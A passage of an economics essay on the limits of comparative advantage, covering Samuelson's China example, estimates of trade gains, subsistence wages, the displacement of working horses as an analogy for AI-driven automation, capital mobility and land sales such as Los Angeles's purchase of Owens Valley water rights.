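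The new English process for making wine in Ricardo's example has the same effect on Portugal. In *On Foreign Trade*, he explains that the Portuguese would go on buying English cloth for a while, paying with money instead of wine. As the money piled up in England, English prices would rise and Portuguese prices would fall, until cloth was no longer worth shipping.

### Samuelson's warning about China

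Nearly two centuries later, Samuelson applied the same logic to American trade with China. He was answering economists who had told the public that free trade must raise American income in the long run.

In his example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of one good or 0.5 units of another. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of the first good or 0.2 units of the second. American workers are 40 times as productive as Chinese workers in the first good but only 2.5 times as productive in the second. With trade, America makes 200 units of the first good, China makes 200 units of the second, and each country ends up with 100 units of each. This doubles real income in both countries.

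Samuelson then lets China improve in two different ways. In one, Chinese workers become four times as productive at making the good China exports, so Americans can buy it more cheaply. In the other, they become 16 times as productive at making the good China imports. A unit of the second good then costs four units of the first in both countries, and trade stops. His figures imply these real incomes per person:

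| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| China improves at what it exports | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| China improves at what it imports | 0.5 | 0.2 |

China gains equally from either improvement, but one doubles American income and the other halves it. The loss lasts as long as the new technology does, even though every American remains employed.

Samuelson admits that the example is overdramatic. An appendix adds a third good, which both countries make at first. When Chinese workers become twice as productive at making it, America stops producing it and imports it instead. Trade grows, world income rises by 19%, and American income falls by 21%. But America still has about 26% more than it would in autarky, so the theorem holds despite that loss.

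In this model, the more productive party loses because a weaker country has caught up in making one of the stronger party's exports. The bread-and-cloth example shows that the weaker party can lose in the same way. Whether a party loses depends on which good its partner gets better at making, regardless of which of them is more productive.

Many readers took the paper as an attack on free trade. Salon's *The perils of extreme moderation* (2006) describes Samuelson, then 91, as a bit contrite about the fuss at a Washington seminar, and reports that he apparently hadn't meant to change sides. Samuelson wrote in the paper that no case for tariffs follows from it. In the two-good example a tariff would be useless, since there would be no imports left to tax. Mankiw (2006), one of the economists Samuelson had set out to correct, accepted the argument and wrote a textbook problem based on it. In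 his summary, trade with China benefits both countries, but growth in China could hurt the United States.

Jagdish Bhagwati, another of Samuelson's targets, replied with Panagariya and Srinivasan in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*. They complain that critics use the word "outsourcing" for several unrelated things, and they reserve it for services bought from a distance. Panagariya (2005) argues that cheap data links allow some services to be traded at a distance for the first time, and that this brings gains just as opening trade in a new good does. He concludes that the usual case for free trade survives "without so much as a scratch".

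Both sides can be right, because they are largely describing different events. Samuelson mentions call-centre workers in South Dakota whose jobs went to Bombay. Panagariya's argument applies if a new cable let Americans buy a service that Indians could already provide, while Samuelson's applies if Indians became better at a service that Americans had been selling abroad. A real case may involve both, and then the net effect on American income depends on how large each effect is.

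Samuelson thought it unlikely that foreign progress, invention after invention, would keep reducing the American gains from trade. He noted that trade had so far grown relative to world output, whereas in his two-good example it disappears. He also gave examples of regions that lost industries to cheaper imitators, such as New England, whose textile mills moved to the American South. Such regions, he thought, often kept growing, but more slowly than they would have otherwise.

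### Japan's gain from opening to trade

To find out how large the gains from trade have been in practice, economists have to estimate how well off a country would be without it. Japan's opening to trade, which had already supported Deardorff's theorem, made such an estimate possible.

Bernhofen (2005), in *The Empirics of Comparative Advantage*, summarises his work with John Brown on Japan's opening to trade. They averaged Japanese market prices over 1851 to 1853, the last years of autarky, and used the averages to value the goods Japan traded in each year from 1868 to 1875. They stopped at 1875 because the new Meiji government's reforms had not yet had much effect on the economy by then. In those years Japan traded mostly simple goods it could make itself, so the old prices were a fair guide to its opportunity costs.

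In all eight years, Japan's imports were worth more at the old prices than its exports, as Deardorff's theorem predicts. If each year's result had been a coin toss, the probability of eight successes would have been 1 in 256, and Bernhofen rejects chance on that basis. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because the years are not independent. Every test used the same prices, and the pattern of trade probably changed little from one year to the next.

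Bernhofen and Brown then measured the gain by asking how much extra income the Japanese would have needed in the early 1850s to afford what they could have consumed with trade. Nobody knows what Japan would have traded then, so they used what it traded after it opened as an estimate. They valued those imports and exports at the prices from before Japan opened, then subtracted the value of the exports from the value of the imports.

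In the bread-and-cloth example, the weaker party imports 100 yards of cloth, worth 100 loaves at its autarky price, and exports 50 loaves. By the same calculation, it gains 50 loaves, or 50% of its original income. Samuelson's measure put the gain at 41% because it accounts for the second 50 yards of cloth being worth less to the weaker party than the first.

After being almost closed to trade for two centuries, Japan gained an estimated 8 or 9% of GDP at most from trading with some of the most productive economies in the world. This figure is an upper limit because opportunity costs may rise as a country makes more of a good. If those costs were constant, as in Ricardo's model, the figure would be exact. The estimate covers only the benefit of exchanging goods at better prices, so it excludes what Japan gained by learning foreign methods or buying machines it had been unable to make.

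An American case suggests gains of a similar size. Bernhofen cites Douglas Irwin's study of the embargo of 1807 to 1809, when the United States cut off its own foreign trade. Irwin estimated that the embargo cost about 5% of GDP. It lasted only about 14 months, which was too short for producers to adjust fully, so the figure is a poor measure of what permanent autarky would have cost.

### Estimating the gain without autarky

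Most countries have no recent period of autarky to study. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in many standard models economists can estimate the gain from just two numbers:

*G = 1 − λ^(1/ε)*

Here *G* is the share of its real income that a country would lose if it stopped trading, and *λ* is the share of its spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, *ε*, measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. If *ε* is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5% relative to purchases of domestic goods.

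Trade makes a country richer by making foreign goods cheaper. Economists can't observe what those goods would have cost in autarky, but they can observe how much people spend on imports now. In autarky people would spend nothing on imports, so *λ*, the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, would be 1. The more reluctant buyers are to switch to foreign goods, the larger the price advantage needed to bring imports to their present level, and the larger the gain from trade.

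In 2000, Americans spent 7% of their money on imports, so *λ* was 0.93. Studies had put the elasticity between 5 and 10, which gives an American gain of between 0.7% and 1.4% of income. The formula holds for a version of Ricardo's model with many goods and countries, and also for models in which firms make different products and only some of them export. These models share strong assumptions, including balanced trade, a single input and an elasticity that stays the same however much a country trades.

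Later estimates are mostly higher. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) reviews estimates from 2 to 8% of GDP. By then imports were about 8% of American spending. At that share, the simple formula gives a gain of 1.7% if the trade elasticity is 5, 4.1% if it is 2, and 0.7% if it is 12. In calculations for 2008, the gain rises from 1.8% to 4.4% when the model has many industries whose products are poor substitutes for each other. It reaches 8.3% when the model also includes the imported parts and materials that American firms use.

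The gains also depend on a country's size. A large economy can produce most of what it buys, which is one reason the American import share is low. In Belgium, where imports are above 30% of spending, the simple formula gives a gain of 7.7%. The gains depend on the trading partners as well. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare allow some countries' products to be closer substitutes than others, the American gain grows from 1.3% in 1995 to 2.3% in 2011. This is partly because more imports were coming from poorer countries such as China, whose products are harder to replace with American ones.

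By this measure, the weaker party in the bread-and-cloth example gains 29%, since it would fall from about 71 back to 50. That is more than three times the highest American estimate, but in the example the weaker party gets the best possible price and spends half its income on imports. None of these studies involves a partner a thousand times as productive, so they can't rule out larger gains where opportunity costs differ much more.

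The formula is also least reliable for the countries that would suffer most under autarky. Economists estimate the elasticity from small changes in trade, often between one foreign supplier and another, and then use it to predict what would happen if all imports stopped. A country with no oil could replace the first few barrels it lost fairly easily, but it could hardly replace the last ones. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite work that finds much larger gains for countries that lack important natural resources, though not for the United States, which has plenty.

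Many economists suspect that the largest gains come from growth, which these calculations leave out. Trade might spread ideas or push firms to innovate. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare find the evidence thin and contradictory. One study found that Chinese competition led European firms to innovate more, and another that it led American firms to innovate less. The case for counting investment is stronger. Trade makes machines cheaper, so countries buy more of them, and one study found that including this effect raised the benefit of lower trade costs by 23%, which would turn a gain of 4% into about 5%.

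## Compare the weaker party's wage with the cost of living

Japan gained at most 8 or 9% of its income by opening to trade. A household with only two-thirds of what it needed would still have gone hungry after a 9% gain. Whether the weaker party can live on what it earns depends on how its real wage, the goods that an hour's pay can buy, compares with the goods it needs to survive.

### The lowest wage the theorem allows

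The theorem puts a lower limit on the weaker party's real wage. In the bread-and-cloth example, employers who compete for workers pay one loaf an hour. Without trade, that loaf would exchange for one yard of cloth. With trade, it exchanges for between one and two yards, depending on the price. Workers can therefore buy as much bread as they could without trade, and at least as much cloth.

In the earlier notation, an hour's pay buys *b* loaves or *b/p* yards. The weaker party buys cloth only if *p* is no higher than *b/c*, so *b/p* is at least *c*, the number of yards a worker could have woven in that hour. The real wage is therefore no lower than it would be without trade, even if the stronger party is a million times as productive. The same reasoning applies if the weaker party sells cloth and buys bread.

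But this limit is only as high as the weaker party's own productivity, and it doesn't depend on how much people need to eat.

### Adding the cost of survival

The subsistence wage is the lowest real wage on which a worker can survive without other income. Suppose it is 0.6 loaf and 0.6 yard per hour, or 60 loaves and 60 yards for the weaker party's 100 hours. Making all of that itself would take the weaker party 120 hours, so it can't survive without trade. If it trades, it can bake 100 loaves, keep 60 and sell 40. It needs at least 60 yards for those 40 loaves, so a yard can cost no more than two-thirds of a loaf.

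The table shows the cost of this basket and of a smaller one, with 0.4 loaf and 0.4 yard, at several prices. An hour's pay is worth one loaf, so the weaker party can live on its wage whenever the basket costs one loaf or less.

| Price of a yard | Cost of 0.6 loaf and 0.6 yard | Cost of 0.4 loaf and 0.4 yard |
|---|---|---|
| One loaf (as in autarky) | 1.20 loaves | 0.80 loaves |
| Three-quarters of a loaf | 1.05 loaves | 0.70 loaves |
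| Two-thirds of a loaf | 1.00 loaf | 0.67 loaves |
| Half a loaf | 0.90 loaves | 0.60 loaves |

With the larger basket, whether the weaker party can survive depends on the price. At a price of three-quarters of a loaf, it still gains from trade but doesn't get enough to live on. It could already survive alone with the smaller basket, so it can survive at any price it would accept. Some baskets are unaffordable even at the best possible price. If survival took 0.8 loaf and 0.6 yard an hour, the basket would cost 1.1 loaves at that price.

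The price depends partly on how many others are selling. Suppose many weaker parties each keep the 60 loaves they need and sell the other 40, and the stronger party still spends half its income on bread. Once it stops baking, it weaves 200,000 yards of cloth and pays 100,000 of them for bread. Each seller needs 60 yards, so that is enough for 1,666 sellers. If there are 2,000, each gets 50 yards and can't live on it, even though each is as productive as before and better off than in autarky.

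An improvement by the stronger party can do the same damage. At half a loaf a yard, the weaker party can buy the larger basket with a tenth of a loaf an hour left over. If the stronger party then doubles its output of bread, the price of cloth rises to one loaf, as in the previous section, and the basket costs 1.2 loaves. The weaker party's wage has fallen back to its autarky level, which is consistent with the theorem, but it can no longer buy the basket it needs to survive.

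### Workers with only their labour to sell

The lower limit on the wage also assumes that the weaker party still has whatever it used in autarky. A loaf takes grain and an oven as well as an hour's work. Someone who owns a field can turn down a bad offer and go on growing wheat, but a labourer who works in another person's field can't. The labourer can fall back only on what a person can produce without land or tools, which may be nothing. A country can therefore be guaranteed to do at least as well as in autarky even though its landless workers aren't.

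In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo describes how such workers can lose even when the farm they work on becomes more profitable. He imagines a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the food that fifty of them eat could feed horses instead. If the horses bring in a larger return, after interest on the money spent on them, the farmer replaces those fifty men. The men have no claim on the extra produce. Unless the farmer's income rises enough to employ them as well as the horses, part of the population becomes what Ricardo calls "redundant". He adds that the men might find work in manufacturing or as servants if the land now yields more.

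Nassau Senior, an English economist of the next generation, rejected Ricardo's argument about machines in general but accepted it for horses, which he called "animated machines", because horses eat food that could have gone to workers. In his example, from *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), twenty men grow enough to feed themselves and six others, who make goods for the farmer. Five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten. If the farmer replaces eight of the men with the horses, he can feed eight people to make goods for him instead of six. But the farm now supports only twenty workers, twelve in the fields and eight making goods, down from twenty-six.

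### What happened to working horses

A century later, machines in turn took over the horses' work. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) warned that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming until tractors replaced them all.

For a long time, new technology had been good for horses. A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, and some observers of the English canal boom expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship more goods, and the demand for horses held up. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on what the case implies for AI, describes how the railway then displaced the coaches that competed with it directly. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell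 from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The engine in cars and tractors was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. In a passage that appears in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

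The American decline was larger. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) counts 26.7 million horses and mules on farms at the peak in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960. The change took decades, partly because early tractors were too clumsy to work among growing crops and partly because horses got cheaper as tractors spread. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half its 1915 price, after adjusting for inflation, so many farmers still found it worth using one.

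But that price soon failed to cover the cost of raising another horse. Olmstead and Rhode find that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of rearing one, led breeders to produce roughly 7 to 9% fewer foals per horse in the herd. By 1931 they were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year that farms needed to maintain their herds. The average age of working horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 by 1935. Relatively few were slaughtered at first. Of the 314,000 that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants killed 6%. The herd shrank mostly because owners didn't replace animals that died.

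Horses could have had a comparative advantage even as tractors replaced them. In an example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods in a day, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough each day can give one of them to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling earns 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds 50 cents a day. If its feed and care cost 60 cents a day, the farmer is better off without it.

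Feed was a large part of that cost. Around 1900, a grown farm horse needed the crops from about three acres each year. Tractors made crops cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, so a horse's subsistence wage fell along with the value of its work. Horses were replaced anyway. The essay's author guesses in the comments that this was because tractors did little to reduce the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. The author admits that this explanation weakens the comparison with people, since advanced AI might make housing and medicine cheaper as well as food. Whether a falling wage drops below subsistence depends on how fast the total cost of living falls.

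### How far people resemble horses

The horses show that an advantage in some task won't keep a worker employed if the work is worth less than the worker's upkeep. They are a poorer guide to what would happen to people. A horse's owner chose its work, kept everything it earned and decided whether to breed another. Horses couldn't save money, learn a different job or move to a town with better ones. When the price of horses fell, their numbers declined mainly because owners bred fewer of them, whereas people whose wages collapse are already alive and need something else to live on.

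In *What about the horses* (2025), the economist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people will avoid the horses' fate. He says engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that an engine was better by about the same factor at every task. AI's lead over people varies much more across tasks, so he expects people to specialise and produce more. He also expects new machines to raise people's productivity, as tractors raised farmers'. And people own the AI systems, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people provide, such as handmade goods, restaurant meals and health care.

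Uneven productivity is the weakest of these defences. The tractor in the example was five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, and the farmer was still better off getting rid of the horse. One reader also pointed out that real horses, unlike engines, could reproduce, heal themselves and learn new skills. Tabarrok acknowledges that people could produce more and still earn less if what they make becomes cheap enough. His point about new machines is stronger because it concerns the value of an hour's work, but it holds only if the machines still need operators. He calls the argument as a whole plausible and supported by history, but not "a mathematical deduction".

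Another reader objected that people have a "biologically-imposed minimum wage" of about 100 watts, roughly the power a human body runs on, while an AI system might do the same work on less. The economist Ben Golub replied to a similar remark that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. A minimum wage applies to everyone, but a person with savings or a pension can take a job that pays less than food costs, so wages below subsistence threaten the lives only of people who have nothing else to live on.

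### Who can afford a healthy diet today

Many people's incomes already fall short of their needs, even without advanced AI. The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026) reports that about 2.7 billion people, a third of the world's population, could not afford a healthy diet in 2025. Statisticians at the Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency, find the cheapest mix of locally available foods that meets dietary guidelines, then compare its cost with household incomes after allowing for other basic needs. The diet cost an average of $4.28 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries.

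High food prices are only part of the reason people can't afford a healthy diet. In low-income countries, the average cost of the diet has fallen since 2023, yet 76.1% of people still couldn't afford it in 2025, barely fewer than the 77.5% in 2017. Their number grew from 482 million to 488 million in the last year. The World Bank also identifies countries where the diet costs less than in most places but an unusually large share of people can't afford it, and attributes this to low or unequal incomes. *UN: One-third of humanity priced out of healthy diets* (Raja, 2026) reports that 750 million of the people who can't afford the diet live in upper-middle-income and high-income countries.

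A healthy diet is a higher standard than survival. According to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), starchy staples provide half of the diet's calories for about a sixth of its cost, so many people who can't afford fruit, vegetables and meat can still get enough calories. In 2025, 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry. Hunger is closer to the failure in the bread-and-cloth example, where the weaker party can't buy its basket.

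Nearly all of these people live in countries that trade, and most depend on markets for at least some of their food. The figures show that trade doesn't ensure an adequate income, but not that it made anyone poorer. UNICEF notes that freer trade is associated with lower food prices overall, and Raja reports that the number of people unable to afford a healthy diet has fallen from a peak of 3.13 billion in 2020. Many people may be better off than they would be without trade and still be unable to eat well, which is consistent with the theorem.

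### Living on something other than wages

If wages did fall below subsistence, people might still live well on other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that this is the likely result of automating all human work. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much richer from investments, property and government payments. (They run Mechanize, a company that wants to bring full automation about as soon as possible, so they have a stake in the conclusion.)

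Barnett and colleagues cite the decline of child labour as a precedent. Families in poor farming societies needed their children's work, and as machines made those families richer, children went to school instead. Children today earn almost nothing but live far better than the children who worked, because adults support them. Barnett and colleagues also note that rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, from less than 10% in the early twentieth century to 15–35% now. They calculate that if full automation made the American economy ten times as large and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult an average of more than $150,000 a year.

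The bread-and-cloth example supports their claim that such payments would be affordable. Suppose the weaker party needs the larger basket and gets nothing from trade. It can bake 60 loaves and weave 40 yards, which leaves it 20 yards short. The stronger party could weave those 20 yards in 36 seconds, and could cover the same shortfall for a thousand such parties in 10 of its 100 hours. But the theorem gives it no reason to do so, because it would receive nothing in return.

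Whether people receive such income depends on what they own and what they can claim from others. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive generous benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. The other 94% are migrants, who are not eligible for most of those benefits. The comparison works for people who will be in the citizens' position, but someone with no shares, property or right to a government payment would be closer to a migrant who had lost his job.

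Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, treat ownership as a critical difference between people and horses. People can live on capital when nobody wants their labour, and they can vote for policies that protect them. But in an extract in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee also warn that capital ownership has always been very uneven and has recently become more so. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* concludes that the effect of robots on most workers depends mainly on who owns the robots, and that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them.

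Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing before full automation might starve. They consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where most families own some assets and governments already redistribute a great deal despite the objections of the wealthy. That record comes from economies that needed most adults to work, so it is weaker evidence about a fully automated one. Their argument also doesn't cover the 488 million people in low-income countries who can't afford a healthy diet today. Few of them are likely to own shares in AI companies, and their governments mostly can't tax those companies.

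## Find out whether land, capital or energy can pass to the stronger party

People who live on income from land or machines may earn the most by renting or selling them to the stronger party. The theorem excludes this possibility because it assumes that each party's inputs stay at home. Ricardo knew that his result depended on this assumption.

### Ricardo's reasons why capital stays put

In *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo admits that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth. The capital and labour that England uses to make cloth would move to Portugal, where making the same cloth takes 90 men instead of 100.

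His figures show how much there is to gain. England uses 220 men to make one cargo of each good for itself, and Portugal uses 170. The table compares what these 390 men can make in three arrangements, assuming the labour needed per cargo stays the same however many are made.

| | Cargoes of cloth | Cargoes of wine |
|---|---|---|
| Each country makes both goods | 2 | 2 |
| England makes only cloth and Portugal only wine | 2.2 | 2.125 |
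| All 390 men work at Portuguese rates | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Complete specialisation produces 10% more cloth and about 6% more wine than autarky. If everyone worked at Portuguese rates, output would rise by another 4% for cloth and 8% for wine. Trade in goods is therefore only the second-best arrangement, provided that English workers who moved to Portugal would be as productive as the Portuguese and that Portugal had enough good land for the extra vines.

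Ricardo thought that capital did move like this within a country. If it earned more in Yorkshire than in London, it would soon go to Yorkshire. That is why, he explains, the labour of 100 Englishmen can't trade for the labour of 80 other Englishmen, although it can trade for that of 80 Portuguese. *An Appraisal of Alternative Ricardian Trade Models* (Brondino and Dvoskin, 2022) describes how a region that is less efficient than the rest of its country can end up deserted, as its firms reinvest elsewhere and its workers follow the jobs. Comparative advantage has not kept production in that region, though the workers may be fine.

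Ricardo expected owners to keep their capital in their own country for two reasons. They feared for its safety when they could not control it directly, and they disliked leaving the country of their birth to live under a strange government and new laws. Most would therefore accept a lower profit at home. He added that he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken.

Ricardo assumed that capital stays at home because its owners are reluctant to invest abroad. That reluctance has weakened a great deal. Brondino and Dvoskin report broad agreement that capital now moves between countries in search of the highest return. Ricardo's assumption can fail simply because owners become more willing to invest abroad, even if neither party's productivity changes.

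### When an input can choose its location

Jones (1980), in *Comparative and Absolute Advantage*, works out what happens when some inputs can move between countries and others can't. Owners of inputs that can't move choose only how to use them, while owners of "footloose" inputs also choose where, and will send them wherever they earn the most. Comparative advantage still governs how the immobile inputs are used, but absolute advantage matters for the footloose ones.

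His model fits the bread-and-cloth example if weaving needs only labour but baking also needs an oven, which its owner will rent to whichever party pays more. The labour that bakes a loaf could still weave one yard of cloth for the weaker party and two for the stronger. Suppose both parties sell in a larger market where a loaf is worth four yards, because its price must also cover the oven. After subtracting labour, the weaker party has three yards left from each loaf to pay for the oven, and the stronger party has two. If a loaf takes an hour in the oven whichever party bakes it, the weaker party can offer three yards an hour against the stronger party's two, so it gets the ovens.

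The stronger party's enormous lead in labour productivity doesn't help it here, because its workers could earn proportionally more by weaving. But suppose it also gets two loaves from each oven-hour, while the weaker party still gets one. It can now pay four yards an hour, so the ovens go to the stronger party even though the weaker party has the comparative advantage in the labour of baking.

The outcome also depends on the price of bread. If a loaf is worth *p* yards, the weaker party can offer *p* − 1 yards for an oven-hour and the stronger party 2(*p* − 2). The stronger party outbids the weaker when a loaf is worth more than three yards and is outbid when it is worth less. A rise in the price of bread can therefore stop the weaker party from baking altogether. Jones points out that this kind of reversal can't happen in the simple Ricardian model.

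Even without ovens, the weaker party can weave a yard an hour. Jones concludes that every country can find something to produce, but that it may end up "empty-handed" in the competition for industries that need inputs that can move between countries. Taxes and political stability matter more in that competition because the owners of those inputs are choosing which country to put them in.

### When every industry needs capital

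The weaker party's workers would be worse off if everything they made required an input that could move to the stronger party. Brewer's *Trade with fixed real wages and mobile capital* (1985) analyses a world in which capital moves freely and real wages can't fall. Brondino and Dvoskin quote his conclusion that a country may then have higher costs than others in every industry, and so produce nothing and employ nobody.

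The usual reply is that wages would fall until employers found something worth making, as the wage rule requires. Brondino and Dvoskin accept this reply in some cases. It holds if labour is the only input. Brewer found that it also holds if employers need capital only to pay wages in advance, and Deardorff showed that it holds with bought materials, as long as the money spent on them doesn't have to earn a return. It can fail when production needs materials or machines and their owners can earn a return elsewhere.

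Suppose the weaker party needs materials worth 0.8 of a loaf to bake each loaf, and 0.8 of a yard to weave each yard. Even if its workers charged nothing, an investor could only turn 0.8 into 1, a return of 25%. If the same money earns 30% in the stronger party's country, nobody will invest in the weaker party's. If the money had to stay at home, its owner might settle for 10%. The materials and the return on them would then take 0.88 of each loaf, leaving 0.12 for wages.

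In general, let *m* be the cost of materials as a share of the price of the product, and *r* the return that capital can earn elsewhere. No wage is low enough to keep an industry going if

*m* (1 + *r*) > 1

A country is shut out of trade completely only if this is true of every industry it has. Since workers need to eat, production would stop some way before wages reached zero.

Crespo, Dvoskin and Ianni (2021), in *Exclusion in 'Ricardian' Trade Models*, argue that economists can no longer neglect this possibility. Bellino and Fratini (2022), in *Absolute advantages and capital mobility in international trade theory*, call the result "desertification" and trace it to the country's low return on capital. Machado (2023), in *Globalization of Production and Absolute Advantage in a Classical Approach*, goes further and gives absolute costs the main role whether or not capital can move. But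 he takes each country's money wages and rate of profit as given, which rules out the fall in wages that normally lets a less productive country compete.

Complete exclusion is probably rare. Brondino and Dvoskin acknowledge that most countries trade actively, and expect a country facing exclusion to restrict trade before that happens. Partial losses are easier to find and have been part of the American debate about free trade. The pro-free-trade blog Cafe Hayek (2018) discusses the doubts of the economist Paul Craig Roberts, who co-wrote a sceptical New York Times article with Senator Charles Schumer.

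AIER, an American research institute that favours free markets, uses Ricardo's example to answer such doubts. It accepts that if English capital could easily move to Portugal, English textile mills would stand idle and their workers would lose their jobs. But it argues that the English as a whole would not necessarily be worse off, and that comparative advantage would still operate.

The mill owners earn more in Portugal, and the workers they leave behind still have a lower opportunity cost than the Portuguese in something. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that those workers will earn as much as they did in autarky, because they no longer have all the capital they worked with then.

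Classical economists reasoned the same way about migration. According to *International Trade and the Equalisation of Factor Prices* (Samuelson, 1948), they expected migration from crowded Europe to America to raise European wages and lower European land rents, because fewer workers would share the same land. If the workers stayed but lost land or machines, their wages would fall.

### An acre that the stronger party wants

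Land can't leave a country, but it can change hands. A version of the bread-and-cloth example with only bread shows how this affects landowners and workers. Each hour of the weaker party's work needs an acre of land to yield one loaf, and yields nothing without it. One more acre gives the stronger party five more loaves after it pays all its other costs.

A woman who farms her own 100 acres gets 100 loaves. The stronger party could get 500 loaves from the same land, so it would pay up to that much to rent it. If the rent is three loaves an acre, she gets 300 loaves without working, and the stronger party is 200 loaves better off. Both sign the lease willingly, and total output is five times as high as before.

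Her neighbour owns no land and rents 100 acres for 0.3 of a loaf each, which leaves him 70 of the 100 loaves he grows. If several stronger parties compete for land, the rent rises to five loaves an acre. He would then owe 500 loaves for land on which he can grow 100, so he would be 400 short even if he kept none for himself. In the original example, there was always some wage at which the weaker party could sell its bread, but here he could stay on the land only by accepting a wage of minus four loaves an hour.

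Many people are both owners and workers. The table shows the income of someone who works 100 acres and owns some of them, before and after the rent rises from 0.3 to 5 loaves, assuming the person finds no other work.

| Acres owned | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 loaves | 0 loaves |
| 10 | 73 loaves | 50 loaves |
| 15 | 74.5 loaves | 75 loaves |
| 50 | 85 loaves | 250 loaves |
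| 100 | 100 loaves | 500 loaves |

A person who owns 15 of the 100 acres gains just enough in rent to be better off overall. If the stronger party faced little competition and could rent the land for 1.2 loaves an acre, a person would need to own about 78 acres to be better off, because the rent would be high enough to push out tenants but too low to make up for much lost work. Lawful, voluntary trade in inputs can therefore enrich the weaker party's owners and ruin its workers, and a person who both owns inputs and works may gain or lose.

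The landless tenant is safe if the stronger party stops wanting more land before the land runs out. An extra acre may add five loaves at first but much less after the stronger party has rented a few thousand. Suppose the tenant needs 0.6 of a loaf an hour to live, as in the earlier example. He can pay at most 0.4 of a loaf for an acre. If the last acre the stronger party could rent would add only 0.2 of a loaf to its output, it will leave that acre to him. The tenant's safety therefore depends on how quickly extra land loses its value to the stronger party, which the theorem does not determine.

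### Energy and AI

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith makes a similar argument about energy. He is optimistic because computing power is scarce, and AI needs it while people don't. But both need energy, so if AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel, electricity or even food. Smith thinks the same thing happened to horses, which lost a competition for urban land and for the time of the people who looked after them.

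He suggests limiting the resources that AI can use and taxing its owners. He expects most governments to do something like this if lives are at stake, but he is unsure whether they will need to, since chips may stay scarcer than energy.

In the acre example, a law that reserves 100 acres for the tenant preserves his 70 loaves but gives up 400 loaves of output, because he produces 100 loaves on that land and the stronger party would have produced 500. A 14% tax on a rent of 500 loaves also raises 70 loaves and gives up no output. But under the tax, the tenant depends on the government to keep giving him the loaves, whereas with the reserved land he can feed himself.

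### Sheep, water and the higher bidder

The enclosures for sheep farming in sixteenth-century England are an early case of land moving to a use that needed fewer workers. Nicholson (1906) discusses them together with the depopulation of the countryside. Wool was profitable, and a flock needed a lot of pasture but few people to look after it. Historians disagree about how many people sheep farming displaced, because many villages had been shrinking since the Black Death. Not every enclosure was a lawful trade. Some landlords paid for the rights they extinguished, but others overrode their tenants' claims to common land.

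Los Angeles is a much better documented case. Between 1905 and 1934, the city negotiated with about 869 farm and ranch owners in Owens Valley, 250 miles away, to buy their land and its water rights. Libecap (2004), in *Transaction Costs*, studied the sales using the city's archives. By 1934, the city owned 95% of the valley's farmland and 88% of its town property. In 1920, the aqueduct from the valley already supplied about four times as much water as the city's local sources.

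The valley was poor farming country, with alkaline soil and a growing season of only 150 days. In 1920 about 7,000 people lived there and grew crops on fewer than 21,000 acres. The better land in the north later sold for an average of $198 an acre. In the San Fernando Valley, near Los Angeles, some land rose from $20 to $2,000 an acre once the water arrived. At first, the higher bidder was partly another farming district with better land. Much of the water went to San Fernando farms because the aqueduct delivered four or five times what the city's households needed and the law required the city to use its water.

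Most of the quarrels were about price. The city wanted to pay what the land was worth for farming in Owens Valley, and the owners wanted a share of what the water was worth in Los Angeles. This is the same disagreement as whether the rent should be one loaf or five. Some owners formed pools to bargain together. Libecap (2005) records in *Chinatown* that opponents periodically dynamited the aqueduct when talks broke down. The owners of the last and most valuable farms held out until 1934.

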